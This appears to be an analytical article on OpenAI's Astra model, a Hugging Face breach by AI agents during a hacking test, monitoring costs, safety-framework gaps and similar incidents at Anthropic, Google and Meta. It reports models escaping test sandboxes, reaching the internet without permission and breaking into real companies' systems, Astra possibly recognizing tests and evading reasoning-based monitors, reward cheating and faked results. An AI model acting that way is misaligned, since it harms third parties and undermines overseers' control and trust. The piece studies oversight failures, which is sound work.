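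Astra's perfect record worries the reviewer more than a moderate improvement would, because Astra may have recognized the test. On tasks taken from real use, Astra remarked 9.6% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewer would have counted a 50–75% fall in misbehaviour as good news. The result from the simulated programming tasks is at the edge of that range, so it is more convincing than the perfect record. Better training could also explain the perfect record, but the test can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that recognized the test.

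OpenAI's monitors may not reliably detect misbehavior by Astra, because they rely heavily on a model's written reasoning and Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, and it released the model with monitoring of all tool use where the product allowed it. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests does not prove Astra will behave reliably elsewhere.

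### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI's new monitoring system inspects patterns inside a model at every token the model produces. If something looks suspicious, the system passes the case to slower, more thorough AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check its actions. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes monitoring as taking a fifth of the machine, which overstates its share of the company's total compute. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for the work it covers, a developer that spent 30% of its compute on monitored work would use another 6% of its total on monitoring.

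Monitoring probably holds up more work in the long run than the two-week pause did. If a developer has a fixed number of chips and monitoring adds 20% to the compute each task needs, it can do only about 83% as many of those tasks as before (1/1.2). Over a year, this is like stopping the work for 61 days. The actual overhead varies a good deal between kinds of training and testing. OpenAI now also monitors customers' use of Astra, which it says takes a significant amount of compute.

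OpenAI says the delays hurt its research but hasn't given a figure. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and engineers had to rebuild systems that other teams were waiting to use. The monitors can also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

### What OpenAI had planned for

OpenAI had foreseen much of the danger. Its Preparedness Framework defined the Critical threshold in April 2025 and required safeguards during development for models that reached it. The framework also warned that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk, and it listed the company's own infrastructure among the possible targets.

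The framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by a model with High-level hacking skills only before large-scale internal deployment. The Hugging Face incident happened during a test designed to bring out the models' hacking skills, in which they ran with fewer safeguards than in ordinary use. OpenAI later repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, and found that these could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems.

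OpenAI had good monitors but did not run them on this test. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. When OpenAI ran its newer monitoring system on records of the incident, it found that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* argues that the models' hacking ability should not have surprised OpenAI, because hacking tests and expert assessments had already pointed to it. One of the outside investigators, though, wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both can be right, since the investigators studied how the models behaved and why, while Epoch AI's argument is about how well the models could hack. Knowing that a model could break out of a test is enough for planning,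 because a developer shouldn't rely on the model not trying.

Staff also missed earlier warnings. In late May, one OpenAI team saw a model access the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious this was, and hacking tests resumed after some repairs. OpenAI stopped the activity about seven weeks after the May incident. It already had a plan for responding to safety incidents but later acknowledged that staff needed clearer rules about when to raise the alarm.

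The framework's largest gap, which *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out in 2025, was its lack of safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI released its first model at the High level for hacking on 5 February 2026, six months before it warned that Astra might be Critical. That would have been a natural time to write the missing standards and start adapting the research systems, since Anthropic had needed at least seven months to build its ASL-3 protections. OpenAI did strengthen its safeguards against misuse with each release that year, but many of its research systems were not ready for a model like Astra, so much of the work on Astra had to wait.

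### Whether the gate worked

OpenAI can argue that its gate worked. Staff found the dangerous ability before release, the company told the public within a day, and it accepted delays in a competitive market. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) broke the news on 7 August and reported that the framework required the slowdown.

The less flattering interpretation is that OpenAI wrote the rules when it already had a valuable model whose development depended on them. Under its framework, the company was to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified the necessary safeguards. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules, but some training and testing continued.

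OpenAI has a defence for not stopping all development of Astra, because on 7 August it had concluded only that the model might be Critical, and it listed stricter controls the same day. However, it had previously treated models as High when it couldn't rule that level out. If it had been equally cautious about the Critical level, it would have stopped all development until the standards were written. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it announced in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient for release, so the rule about halting development never had its full effect.

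The threshold was useful as a warning, and it gave OpenAI a reason to delay a product it badly wanted to sell. It was much less useful for planning, because the company still had to decide what safety measures to build and how much would be enough. The people who made those decisions also judged whether the company had met its own standard.

OpenAI was also lucky in its timing. It had paused its research work and RL training because of the break-in, before anyone concluded that Astra might be Critical. By 7 August, its engineers had spent about two and a half weeks improving isolation and monitoring. Without the break-in, they would probably have started that work later, and OpenAI would have either delayed Astra longer or released it with weaker protection.

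More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Some saw the pauses as a success for the letter, though the pseudonymous commentator Roon hoped that companies would act before an incident next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the slowdown a good first step but wanted pauses that outsiders could predict and verify. He said that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

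The critics gained another argument after the restart. OpenAI revealed that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August, the day it restarted the large run, so this was probably the same run. On 1 September, it put the model to work on famous unsolved mathematical problems, using about 10,000 agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that on 8 September, five days after releasing Astra, OpenAI described the new model as "significantly more capable".

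The review of Astra's system card concludes that pauses will mean little if a company can surpass its best model within days. This somewhat exaggerates the speed, because the final days of training usually build on months of research and pretraining. Still, large-scale use began four days after training started. That is enough time for a review like Anthropic's 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview, but far less than the month Anthropic once allowed for a full assessment.

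The restart conditions also left at least one route to the internet open, and OpenAI had to pause training again after the DNS incident of 20 September. The monitors did much better this time, detecting the behaviour within 15 minutes.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had entered real companies' systems. In August it found a fourth incident that the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into someone else's system in January, and Anthropic had not noticed for about half a year.

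Anthropic had started preparing for more capable models well before July. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat for rewards, so they discarded three days of training, changed the tasks, and continued from an earlier checkpoint. In April, the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also froze changes to its RL tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. These measures took a good deal of time, but Anthropic could choose when to take them.

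In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says that it had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside organizations. It watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. The three incidents reported in July happened because an outside tester's systems were mistakenly connected to the internet. A developer that secures only its own computers can therefore lose control of a model it lends to someone else.

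Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and paused higher-risk RL tasks for several weeks. It now asks outside testers to check that the test environment is sealed, monitor the model live and make sure each task has a solution. OpenAI's experience supports checking for solutions. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

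Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Google DeepMind's April framework had not required safeguards against a model's own actions during development. Meta's incident shows that the problem extended beyond the three companies with the best-documented plans.

METR has counted 44 cases in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would need to run the models involved and examine their training data, so developers would have to arrange access before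 the next incident.
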